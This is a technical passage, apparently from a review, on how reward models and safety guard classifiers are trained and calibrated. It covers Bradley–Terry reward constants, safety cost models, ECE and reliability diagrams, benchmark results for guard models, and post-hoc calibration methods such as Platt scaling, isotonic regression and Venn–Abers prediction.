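Best-of-n selection draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards within a prompt matters, so the free constant has no effect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever the size of its rewards. However, best-of-n always returns a response, so if all n are harmful, it returns the least bad of them.

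Other gates compare responses to different prompts, or compare a reward with a fixed number.

| Use | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The order of responses to one prompt |
| Keeping the top two responses to each prompt | The order of responses to one prompt |
| Keeping the top 30% of a whole dataset | An order that holds across prompts |
| Accepting every response above 1.5 | A scale on which 1.5 always means the same quality |
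| Blocking every response with a harm score above zero | A zero that marks the boundary between safe and unsafe |

The Bradley–Terry loss determines only what the first two rows need. The uses in the other rows may still work, because training gives some value to the constants that the loss leaves undetermined, and those values might be useful. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six open reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. It used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses with the highest rewards had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection.

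They then estimated each prompt's average reward from separate responses and subtracted it from the scores of that prompt's responses. This doesn't change the order of responses to the same prompt, so accuracy on a pairwise benchmark would be the same. But the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest drops were in models trained on comparisons. The per-prompt constants, which the loss doesn't determine, had therefore contained information about quality. One plausible reason is that the features that make one answer to a prompt better than another, such as completeness, also make the answers to some prompts better overall than the answers to others.

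A fixed cut-off was much less consistent when the data changed. A cut-off chosen to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of the responses in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The higher share isn't proof of an error, because the responses in HelpSteer2 come from other sources and may be better. Still, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' rewards on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. A team that filters training data should at least check how much a cut-off keeps each time its prompts change.

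Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own models, with and without each prompt's average rating as an extra target. For the larger model, the extra target raised the average rating of the kept responses by 0.12 points but lowered pairwise accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%. Choosing a filter by pairwise accuracy would therefore have selected the version that kept lower-rated responses on average.

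*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to convert rewards into probabilities for uses such as safety gating. A layer whose only input is the reward can't remove an offset that varies by prompt. If a reward of 1.5 goes with a 2% chance of harm on one prompt and a 40% chance on another, the layer can at best return an average of the two.

### Cost models

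A more direct solution is to include information in the training loss about where zero should be. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a cost model for harm and a separate reward model for helpfulness. Annotators choose the more harmful of two responses and label each one safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of the project's 14 harm categories.

Write c(a) for the cost of the more harmful response and c(b) for the cost of the other, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss, as given in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), is

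−log σ(c(a) − c(b)) − log σ(s_a c(a)) − log σ(s_b c(b)).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are ordinary logistic losses, one for each response. Adding a constant to both costs changes these two terms, and they make a cost of zero correspond to roughly even odds of an unsafe label.

The costs still aren't quite log-odds of harm, because the comparison term in the loss also affects them. Suppose two responses each have a 5% chance of an unsafe label, and 90% of annotators find the first one more harmful. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when σ(c) is 8.6% for the first response and 1.4% for the second, rather than 5% for both.

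*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises this design because the comparison forces one of two harmless responses to have a higher cost. It shows two safe responses that the Safe RLHF model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. The paper's own model, trained as a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, gave them 0.05 and 0.35. The objection is right in principle, but the comparison term probably doesn't explain errors of that size. When the loss for a single pair is at its minimum, the two values of σ(c) have the same sum as the two true probabilities of an unsafe label, so a pair of nearly harmless responses can't produce a 0.80. The paper also suggests that the Safe RLHF model reacts to keywords, which seems a more likely cause.

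The cut-off at zero depends on the two loss terms that use the safe and unsafe labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats every response with a cost above zero as harmful, but says it leaves out "additional loss terms that expand the margins in cost modeling". If these are the same two terms, the remaining loss doesn't determine where zero is, and the cut-off needs another justification.

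### Letting annotators reject everything

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets annotators reject both responses in a comparison and fixes the reward of rejection at zero. A response's reward then equals the log-odds that an annotator would accept it rather than reject it, so a reward of 2.3 means a 91% chance of acceptance. The reward also accounts for any variation in annotators' strictness between prompts.

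This works only if the training data keep the natural share of rejections. If the developers drop half of the rejections to balance the dataset, every reward rises by log 2, or 0.69, and a response with a 50% chance of acceptance appears to have a 67% chance. Class weights shift the odds in a guard model in the same way.

Rho and Lee tested the method in a small simulation that used a sentiment classifier in place of a human annotator and counted a continuation of a film review as acceptable if it was positive. When the system drew one response per prompt, 104 unacceptable responses got a reward above zero. When it chose the highest-scoring of 32 responses, 210 did, although the average quality rose. The highest of 32 rewards is often high because the reward model has made an error. If 95% of responses to a hard prompt score below zero, the chance that at least one of 32 scores above zero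 is 81%.

Their remedy is a cut-off that rises with the number of responses drawn, from 0.26 for four to 0.75 for 32. They set it so that the best of n responses to a hard prompt is no more likely to pass than a single response was to score above zero. The system draws 16 responses, stops if one passes, and otherwise draws 16 more. This reduced the number of unacceptable responses that passed from 210 to 63, with only a small drop in average quality. The test is very different from a real safety gate, but the same problem affects any gate that compares the best of several scores with a cut-off chosen for a single score.

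### Quality labels and reference answers

Annotators can also grade each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to assign a probability to each of several ratings, and uses labels of good, normal and bad to tie parts of the rating scale to levels of quality. Adding the labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, since picking the better response doesn't require an absolute scale. The researchers' evidence that the scores also reflect absolute quality comes from analyzing their distribution.

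Fang and colleagues use two yes-or-no labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds an upper threshold. Their model gives each response an average quality and a spread, which represents disagreement between people. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every average and spread doesn't change the predicted preferences. The two labels make it possible to determine both. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1.

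On the dataset where the Bradley–Terry model had done worse on PPE-P than always stating 50%, the best version with labels improved the Brier score from 0.267 to 0.246, slightly better than that baseline. On RewardBench, it improved the score from 0.169 to 0.141. The researchers made the labels by cutting the scores of an existing reward model or an AI judge at two quantiles of the training set, rather than collecting them from people. "Good" therefore means good by the standards of that dataset, and when the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, the labels also depend on its arbitrary constants. The Brier scores can't reveal this problem because they also measure only predictions about pairs.

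Reference answers have a similar limitation. *RRC* (2026) rewards a response according to how many of a few reference answers it beats. On every prompt, beating all of them means that the response is better than what the reference model usually writes. If the reference model usually writes something dangerous on a prompt, a dangerous response can still get the full reward.

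## Measuring whether scores match observed frequencies

The training loss determines what a score would mean if training had worked perfectly. To learn what the score means in practice, a team has to check it against labelled cases. The team labels a sample of inputs, plots the results in a reliability diagram, summarises the diagram as a single number, and estimates how much of that number could be due to chance.

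The sample should come from the traffic that the classifier will handle, because the share of inputs at a given score that are harmful depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose 100 inputs in that traffic score 0.7 and 70 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. A team that tests the classifier only on harmful inputs will see just those 70 and conclude that inputs scoring 0.7 are harmful 100% of the time. Public test sets usually have a much higher proportion of harmful inputs than real traffic, and some contain only harmful inputs.

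### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows labelled inputs grouped into bins by score. Each bin has one point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful inputs on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin overstate the danger. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's mean score rather than the bin's midpoint, because the scores may cluster at one end of the bin.

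Each point needs an error bar. If a bin has n inputs and a share r of them is harmful, the standard error of r is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. The table gives an example with 1,000 requests and three bins.

| Score range | Requests | Mean score | Harmful | Share harmful | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 60 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
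| 0.67 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

All three points are at least three standard errors below the diagonal, so this classifier exaggerates throughout.

Some researchers draw a smoothed curve instead of using bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did this for language models that answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 followed the diagonal closely. The curve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was nearly flat, which means the model's accuracy barely changed with its stated confidence.

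### Expected calibration error

ECE averages the gaps in the diagram, weighting each by the number of inputs in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |r_b − q_b|.

Here N is the total number of inputs, n_b is the number in bin b, r_b is the share of those that are harmful and q_b is their mean score. In the example, ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.30, or 3.3%.

This result looks good because 90% of the weight comes from easy requests that nearly everyone would call safe. For the other 100 requests, ECE is 24%. A team that relied on the top bin would expect 36 of its 40 requests to be harmful, but only 24 are.

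Small scores raise a similar problem. If inputs that score 0.001 are harmful 1% of the time, the classifier understates the probability of harm tenfold. Lane points out that the ECE still stays small. These inputs can add at most 0.009 to it.

ECE also ignores resolution, so the useless classifier that gives every input the base rate has an ECE of zero. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides a less extreme example. It tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and half of the items were harmful. Of the five models it ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

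The choice of bins can hide errors too. Suppose 100 inputs score 0.62 and 78 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.78 and 62 are harmful. If one bin covers both groups, its mean score and its share of harmful inputs are both 0.70, so the gap is zero. With a bin for each group, both gaps are 0.16. Using more bins would reveal these errors, but *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that it also leaves fewer inputs in each bin, which makes the estimate noisier.

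According to Lane, bins that each hold the same number of inputs give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. But they are poorly suited to safety traffic. If 99% of requests score below 0.05, ten such bins will put every score from 0.05 to 1 into the top bin, along with many lower scores.

Even without bins, ECE can jump when the scores barely change. If half the inputs are harmful and a classifier gives every input 0.5, its ECE is zero. If it instead gives the harmful inputs 0.501 and the harmless ones 0.499, its ECE is 49.9%, although it separates the two classes perfectly. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a classifier can be arbitrarily close to calibrated and still have an ECE of almost one half. With bins, the ECE in this example depends on whether a bin edge falls at 0.5.

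*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that no method can reliably estimate a version of ECE that squares the gaps unless it assumes something about the data. An exact score such as 0.70312 may occur only once, so any estimate has to use examples with nearby scores. An ECE figure should therefore be reported with the number and type of bins, the diagram, and a proper loss such as the Brier score.

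### Confidence in the verdict and probability of harm

Most studies of guard models measure the calibration of confidence, which is the probability assigned to the predicted label. A score of 0.1 for harm therefore counts as 90% confidence in "safe". Operators usually want to know whether the probability of harm is calibrated, and it can be miscalibrated even when confidence is well calibrated.

Suppose a guard assigns a 0.9 probability of harm to 100 inputs, of which 80 are harmful, and a 0.1 probability to another 100, of which none are. It has 90% confidence in all 200 verdicts, and 180 of them are correct, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the probabilities of harm it assigns are 10 percentage points too high in both groups. The errors cancel because overstating harm makes a guard overconfident when it says "unsafe" and underconfident when it says "safe".

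For rare harms, confidence is even less informative. Suppose a guard assigns a 2% probability of harm to requests that are harmful 0.1% of the time. It is then 98% confident in "safe" verdicts that are 99.9% accurate. The gap is only 1.9 percentage points, but the guard overstates the risk twentyfold.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the benign items, ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. These figures show the direction of the model's errors, but they don't test calibration, because even a calibrated classifier would have a nonzero ECE on each class. If 80 of 100 inputs that score 0.8 are harmful, the classifier is calibrated on the full 100, but on the 80 harmful inputs it is 80% confident and always right, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points.

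### How much could be chance

Teams usually estimate the margin of error on ECE with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their labelled data, allowing repeats, recalculate ECE, and do this many times. From 2,000 such samples, Hu obtained 95% intervals of 10.5% to 15.3% for OLMo-2-7B and 34.3% to 39.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, so chance does not explain the difference in ECE between the two models.

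ECE is also too high on small samples, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for this. Chance moves each point off the diagonal, and ECE counts every gap as positive. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 7% with 200 inputs spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.7% with 20,000. Hu pooled the seven benchmarks partly because each has only about 200 items.

Lane describes a variant, consistency resampling, that keeps the classifier's scores but draws new labels from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the result is the ECE that a calibrated classifier would have on the same scores. A team can then see how far its own classifier's ECE exceeds that value.

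### The 2024 study of guard models

The October 2024 study by Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets, using 15 equal-width bins. All nine guards could judge responses, and six could also judge prompts. The table gives the average ECE as a percentage. The middle column shows the average recalculated without HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, two prompt sets that contain only harmful prompts.

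| Guard model | Prompts, all seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| MD-Judge | | | 11.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | | 17.8 |
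| HarmBench-Llama | | | 28.0 |

The averages ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, like WildGuard, were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts, but the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were not overconfident in this way. Calibration was generally worse on adversarial prompts.

These guards were still poorly calibrated when the two all-harmful sets are excluded, but their ranking changes. WildGuard drops from first to second, and the first Llama Guard moves from clearly last to level with most of the others. On a set with no safe prompts, a guard does well by flagging nearly everything with high confidence, so the result depends more on recall than on calibration.

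The researchers found one cause of the errors by replacing chatbots' responses with a blank space. A blank response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and only 16% after an unsafe one, so its score partly reflected the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* later found the same fault in other guards by pairing the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses flagged rose by 31 percentage points for WildGuard and 42 points for Qwen3Guard, but by less than one point for two guards that use separate templates for prompts and responses.

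### Newer guard models

In September 2026, *Safety Reconstructed* tested 13 guards on seven datasets not used to train its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows the averages for six of the guards.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
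| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Newer guards aren't consistently better. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures, and Qwen3Guard, which was best at ranking inputs, had the highest ECE of the six. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, and well above the 0.69 that a guard would get by always answering 50%. It must have given some correct labels a probability close to zero, which barely affects ECE.

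These ECE figures are lower than those of 2024, even for the same guards, but this does not establish that calibration has improved. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also tested several of the old guards on benchmarks with the same names, and the results of the three studies differ widely.

| Guard and benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|---|
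| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 17.4% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 32.3% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| MD-Judge, BeaverTails | 10.9% | 0.9% | |

The guards hadn't changed, so the difference probably comes from how each team prompted them, read their probabilities, binned the results or sampled the data. The two 2026 studies roughly agree, which gives some reason to trust their lower figures. Still, it's safer to compare guards within one study than across studies.

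Overlap between training and test data can also make a guard look well calibrated. In tests by Choi and colleagues, BeaverDam, which was trained on the BeaverTails dataset, had an ECE of 1.4% on the BeaverTails test set and 11.1% on HarmBench responses. Hu separated benchmarks with known overlap from the rest. On the benchmarks without known overlap, four dedicated guards had an average ECE of 13%, compared with 20.5% for general-purpose models.

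Specialised material is harder for most guards. Choi and colleagues built an expert-checked test set of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. On its prompts, ECE was 11.7% for WildGuard, 19.7% for Llama Guard 3 and 43.3% for ShieldGemma. Their own guard had an ECE of 5.4%, but they had trained it on data from the same process that produced the test set.

Some individual tests gave better results. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label. Other results are much worse. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give the same verdict on paraphrases, which improved the calibration of most of them, but ShieldGemma 9B still had an ECE of 46% on BeaverTails. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained second models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct. On 13 datasets that those models hadn't seen, the best combination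 had an average ECE of 20.6%, so adding a second model did not produce dependable probabilities either.

Researchers can also prompt a guard to state its confidence. Hu had each general-purpose model rate its certainty from 1 to 10, and these ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models. However, the token probabilities were better at identifying which verdicts were wrong.

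### Measuring rare events

Safety thresholds often lie where labelled data are scarcest. A team may want to refuse fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests, or to review anything with a 1% chance of serious harm.

Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in n requests would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% when n is 2,995. When there are no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. These figures assume that the requests are independent, so 3,000 variations on 30 templates would be much weaker evidence.

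Few published tests are large enough for this. In *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on 339 benign prompts that contained words typical of prompt injections, which only shows that its false-alarm rate on such prompts is below about 0.9%. Choi and colleagues report that WildGuard's recall on the XSTest benchmark was 91% at a false-positive rate of 1%. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so the threshold depended on the two or three that scored highest.

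Such a threshold may not exist for a guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the guard that reasons before its verdict kept only about a tenth of its recall when the researchers limited false positives to 1%.

Checking small probabilities takes even more data. If a score of 0.001 is accurate, 25,000 requests with that score will include about 25 harmful ones, and chance will typically move the count by 5, or 20%, either way. The ten equal bins of a standard ECE calculation don't help, because they group every score from 0 to 0.1 together. Bins of 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.001 to 0.01 and so on are more useful. So is the ratio of expected to observed harm, one of the 82 measures that Lane reviews. If the scores in a sample add up to 50 and reviewers find 200 harmful requests, the ratio is 0.25, so the scores understate the number of harmful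 requests by a factor of four.

Teams can save effort by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring requests and weighting the results to match the traffic. In the next example, a team labels 1,000 requests from each of three score bands.

| Score | Requests in traffic | Harmful among 1,000 labelled | Estimated harmful in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 9,000 | 50 | 450 |
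| Below 0.01 | 990,000 | 0 | 0 to 2,970 |

The bottom row matters most because finding no harm in 1,000 requests shows only that the rate is below 0.3%, so the row's 990,000 requests could include up to 2,970 harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier might catch anywhere from 15% of the harmful requests (600 of 4,020) to 57% (600 of 1,050). To narrow this range, the team would have to label many more requests that look safe.

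### When annotators disagree

All these measurements depend on the labels being correct, and when harmful requests are rare, a few labeling mistakes can dominate the result. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the labels will show a harm rate of about 1.1%. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.001 will then look about 11 times too low.

Annotators often disagree about what counts as harmful, even when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose 70% of annotators would call each of 100 requests harmful, and a guard scores each request 0.7. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each request, about 70 will be labeled harmful and the guard will look calibrated. If the team uses majority votes, all 100 will be labeled harmful and the guard will look underconfident by 30 percentage points. Individual labels suit a team that wants to predict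 how many flags a single reviewer will uphold, while majority votes suit a team whose policy defines harm by majority.

Neither kind of label measures intent. Every annotator might call the vaccine question harmless, even though 3% of the people who send it mean harm. A guard calibrated to those labels would give the question a score of 0, and adding more annotators wouldn't change that. Estimating the 3% would require evidence about the senders, such as the results of account investigations.

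A written policy can settle some disagreements, but the meaning of the score then depends on that policy. The Aegis dataset has a "needs caution" label for borderline content. Its developers trained one guard, Aegis Defensive, to treat this content as unsafe and another, Aegis Permissive, to treat it as safe. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the Defensive guard wrongly flagged an average of 28% of safe prompts on public benchmarks, compared with 13% for the Permissive guard. Their average ECE was almost the same, at 9.2% and 9.0%, but a score of 0.6 still refers to a different kind of event for each guard, because only the Defensive guard counts borderline content as unsafe.

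Many test sets avoid the problem by dropping disputed cases. The ToxiGen dataset includes human ratings of toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu left out every statement rated 3. Choi and colleagues discarded 4.8% of their generated examples because three AI labellers couldn't agree on a category. Dropping disputed cases makes the remaining labels more reliable. When Hu had two AI judges relabel 150 items from the other six benchmarks, their agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it also removes many of the cases for which a score near 0.5 would be right, so guards that always answer with near certainty look better calibrated than they would on real traffic.

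When a guard scores a response that the chatbot is still writing, the eventual harm is uncertain even if all annotators agree. *ProbGuard* (2026) predicts the risk from as few as the first five tokens, and its target comes from several sampled continuations rather than one label. If a quarter of the continuations from an opening are harmful, the correct score is 0.25. That score applies only to the chatbot that wrote the continuations, since another might turn the same opening into a refusal every time.

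## Calibrating scores after training

When a classifier's scores don't match the observed frequencies, a team can often fix them without retraining it. In post-hoc calibration, the team labels a fresh sample of cases, fits a function that turns scores into probabilities, and applies it to every later score. If 60 of 100 sampled requests with scores near 0.9 turn out to be harmful, the function should turn 0.9 into about 0.6. The method needs only scores and labels, so it can be applied to hinge-trained SVMs, guard models and even commercial moderation services. But it gives inputs with the same score the same probability, so it can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one if the classifier scored them the same.

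### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) proposed the best-known method for SVMs in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. It passes the score f through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B:

P(harmful given f) = 1/(1 + e^(Af + B)).

A is normally negative, so the probability rises with the score. With A = −1 and B = 0, the curve is the ordinary logistic link. The log-odds of harm are −Af − B, which is linear in f. The method therefore assumes that each extra point of score multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor. With A = −2, that factor is e², or about 7.4.

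Platt chose a sigmoid because the frequency of SVM scores within each class seemed to fall off exponentially, and applying Bayes' rule to two exponentials gives a sigmoid. Some earlier researchers had instead fitted a bell curve to each class's scores. If the two bell curves have different widths, the wider one is higher at both extremes, so beyond some point a higher score means a lower probability of harm.

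A and B are the values that minimise log loss on the labelled sample. Because log loss is strictly proper, this second stage can produce calibrated probabilities from a classifier trained with hinge loss.

The sample used to fit the curve should not include examples that trained the SVM. Hinge loss leaves many training examples with a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new inputs rarely get those scores, so a curve fitted to training scores would describe a pattern that new scores don't follow. Platt suggested holding out 30% of the data to fit the curve. Alternatively, a team can split the data into three parts, train an SVM on each pair of parts and use it to score the third. Every example then helps to fit the curve, but the team has to train more SVMs.

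A small sample causes a different problem. If every harmful case happens to score above every harmless one, log loss keeps falling as the curve gets steeper, and the fit ends up as a jump from 0% to 100%. Platt therefore replaced the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets:

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful cases and 1/(N₋ + 2) for harmless ones,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. *Probability Calibration Trees* explains that these follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. With 20 harmful and 180 harmless cases, the targets are 0.955 and 0.0055. If all the harmful cases shared one score and all the harmless cases another, the fitted curve would give exactly these two probabilities, which is sensible, since 180 harmless examples are no basis for stating 0.01%. The targets approach 1 and 0 as the sample grows, unlike those in ordinary label smoothing.

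Fitting a slope and an intercept doesn't take much data, but the precision of the fit depends far more on the number of harmful cases than on the total number of cases. With 20 harmful cases in a random sample of 200, the 95% margin of error on the overall odds of harm is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. This margin doesn't include the uncertainty in the slope.

Platt also published a program for fitting the curve, and Lin, Lin and Weng found two faults in it in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. The program used the same target for every example when it calculated the loss. It also calculated 1 − p by subtraction, which can round to zero when p is close to 1 and make the logarithm in the loss infinite. Lin, Lin and Weng rearranged the formula to avoid the rounding problem. They also proved that the loss is convex in A and B, so a standard search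 can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

They fixed the target error in Platt's program and compared it with their own on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On one dataset, both programs had the same average loss. On the other, Platt's program averaged 589 overflow errors per problem and ended with a slightly higher loss, 158.62 against 157.83. LIBSVM, a popular SVM library, has included the corrected method since version 2.6, and the method is a good starting point for anyone writing their own version.

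Platt scaling is still used, for example in AlignTree. In June 2026, however, scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) deprecated the "probability" option that applied it automatically in the library's two SVM classifiers. The developers plan to remove the option in version 1.11 because it isn't thread-safe, so parts of a program running at the same time can interfere with each other.

The recommended replacement is CalibratedClassifierCV, a general calibration wrapper, with its "ensemble" setting turned off. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this follows the same procedure as the old option. The wrapper uses copies of the SVM to score examples that those copies weren't trained on, fits a curve to the scores, and combines that curve with an SVM trained on all the data. It can also calibrate an existing classifier, but then users have to keep the calibration data separate from the training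 data themselves.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the labelled sample. An algorithm called pool adjacent violators finds it:

1. Sort the cases by score and use each label, 0 or 1, as the first estimate.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average.
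3. Repeat, averaging over whole merged blocks, until no estimate is higher than the next.

The table works through six cases and adds the Platt curve for comparison.

| Score | Harmful | After the first merge | Isotonic result | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | No | 0 | 0% | 29% |
| −0.9 | Yes | 0.5 | 33% | 37% |
| −0.4 | No | 0.5 | 33% | 45% |
| 0.3 | No | 0 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 1 | 100% | 64% |
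| 1.2 | Yes | 1 | 100% | 69% |

The harmful case at −0.9 comes just before a harmless one, so the algorithm merges them into a group with an estimate of 0.5. The next estimate is 0, which is lower than 0.5, so the algorithm merges all three cases into a group with an estimate of one-third. The estimates are then in order.

*Beta calibration* (Kull, Filho and Flach, 2017) describes the same result through the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. Stretching a line over the top of the curve gives its convex hull, and each straight segment of the hull is one merged block. A segment's slope is the share of all harmful cases that fall in the block divided by the share of all harmless cases that do. The middle block here contains one of the three harmful cases and two of the three harmless ones, so its slope is 0.5. Because the two classes are equally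 common, the odds of harm are also 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any shape, but it estimates each block's probability from only the cases in that block. Here the estimate of 0% comes from one case and the estimate of 100% from two. The Platt curve gives less extreme estimates, partly because it is fitted to all six cases and partly because the softer targets are 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0 in a sample this small. An estimate of 0% is risky in safety work because the log loss becomes infinite if even one harmful request receives it. Isotonic regression also gives every case in a block the same estimate, so it discards any correct ordering within the block.

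### Venn–Abers prediction

Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej devised Venn–Abers prediction, which keeps the flexibility of isotonic regression while showing how little data may support an estimate. For each new input, the method runs isotonic regression twice, once with the input added to the sample as a harmless case and once as a harmful one. The two estimates for the input, p₀ and p₁, are the ends of an interval.

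Suppose a new request scores 1.5, higher than any of the six cases above. If we add it to the sample as harmless, the last three labels are 1, 1 and 0, which isotonic regression averages to p₀ = 2/3. If we add it as harmful, its estimate is p₁ = 1. The interval therefore runs from 67% to 100%, whereas isotonic regression alone would give 100%. If a user needs a single number, a common choice is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 75% here.

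Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases in a sample are all harmless and a new request scores below all of them. Isotonic regression gives the request a 0% probability of being harmful. The Venn–Abers interval runs from 0% to about 0.1%, because adding the request to the sample with a harmful label makes one harmful case in 1,001.

Unlike the other methods, this one guarantees that the estimate computed with the input's true label is perfectly calibrated. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any sample size, provided the sample and the new input come from the same traffic in random order. Because the true label isn't known in advance, the team can't tell which of the two estimates the guarantee covers. With a large sample the two are nearly equal, so this makes little difference. If the interval between them is wide, the team needs more labelled cases with similar scores.

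### Temperature scaling and beta calibration

Neural networks often need only a small adjustment, because training with log loss has already put their outputs on a logistic scale. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T. For a guard model with two verdicts, let z be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". The adjusted probability of harm is then

1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017 to correct the overconfident image classifiers they had tested. The method divides a classifier's logit by a constant, T, before converting it to a probability. A team picks the T that minimises log loss on a labelled sample. Values above 1 pull probabilities towards 50%, and values below 1 push them away from it. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the inputs or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

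Temperature scaling always leaves an output of 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a guard that consistently overstates harm. Platt scaling applied to z can, because its offset B shifts the whole curve.

Kull and colleagues designed beta calibration for scores that already lie between 0 and 1. For a score s, it sets the log-odds of harm to

a log s − b log(1 − s) + c.

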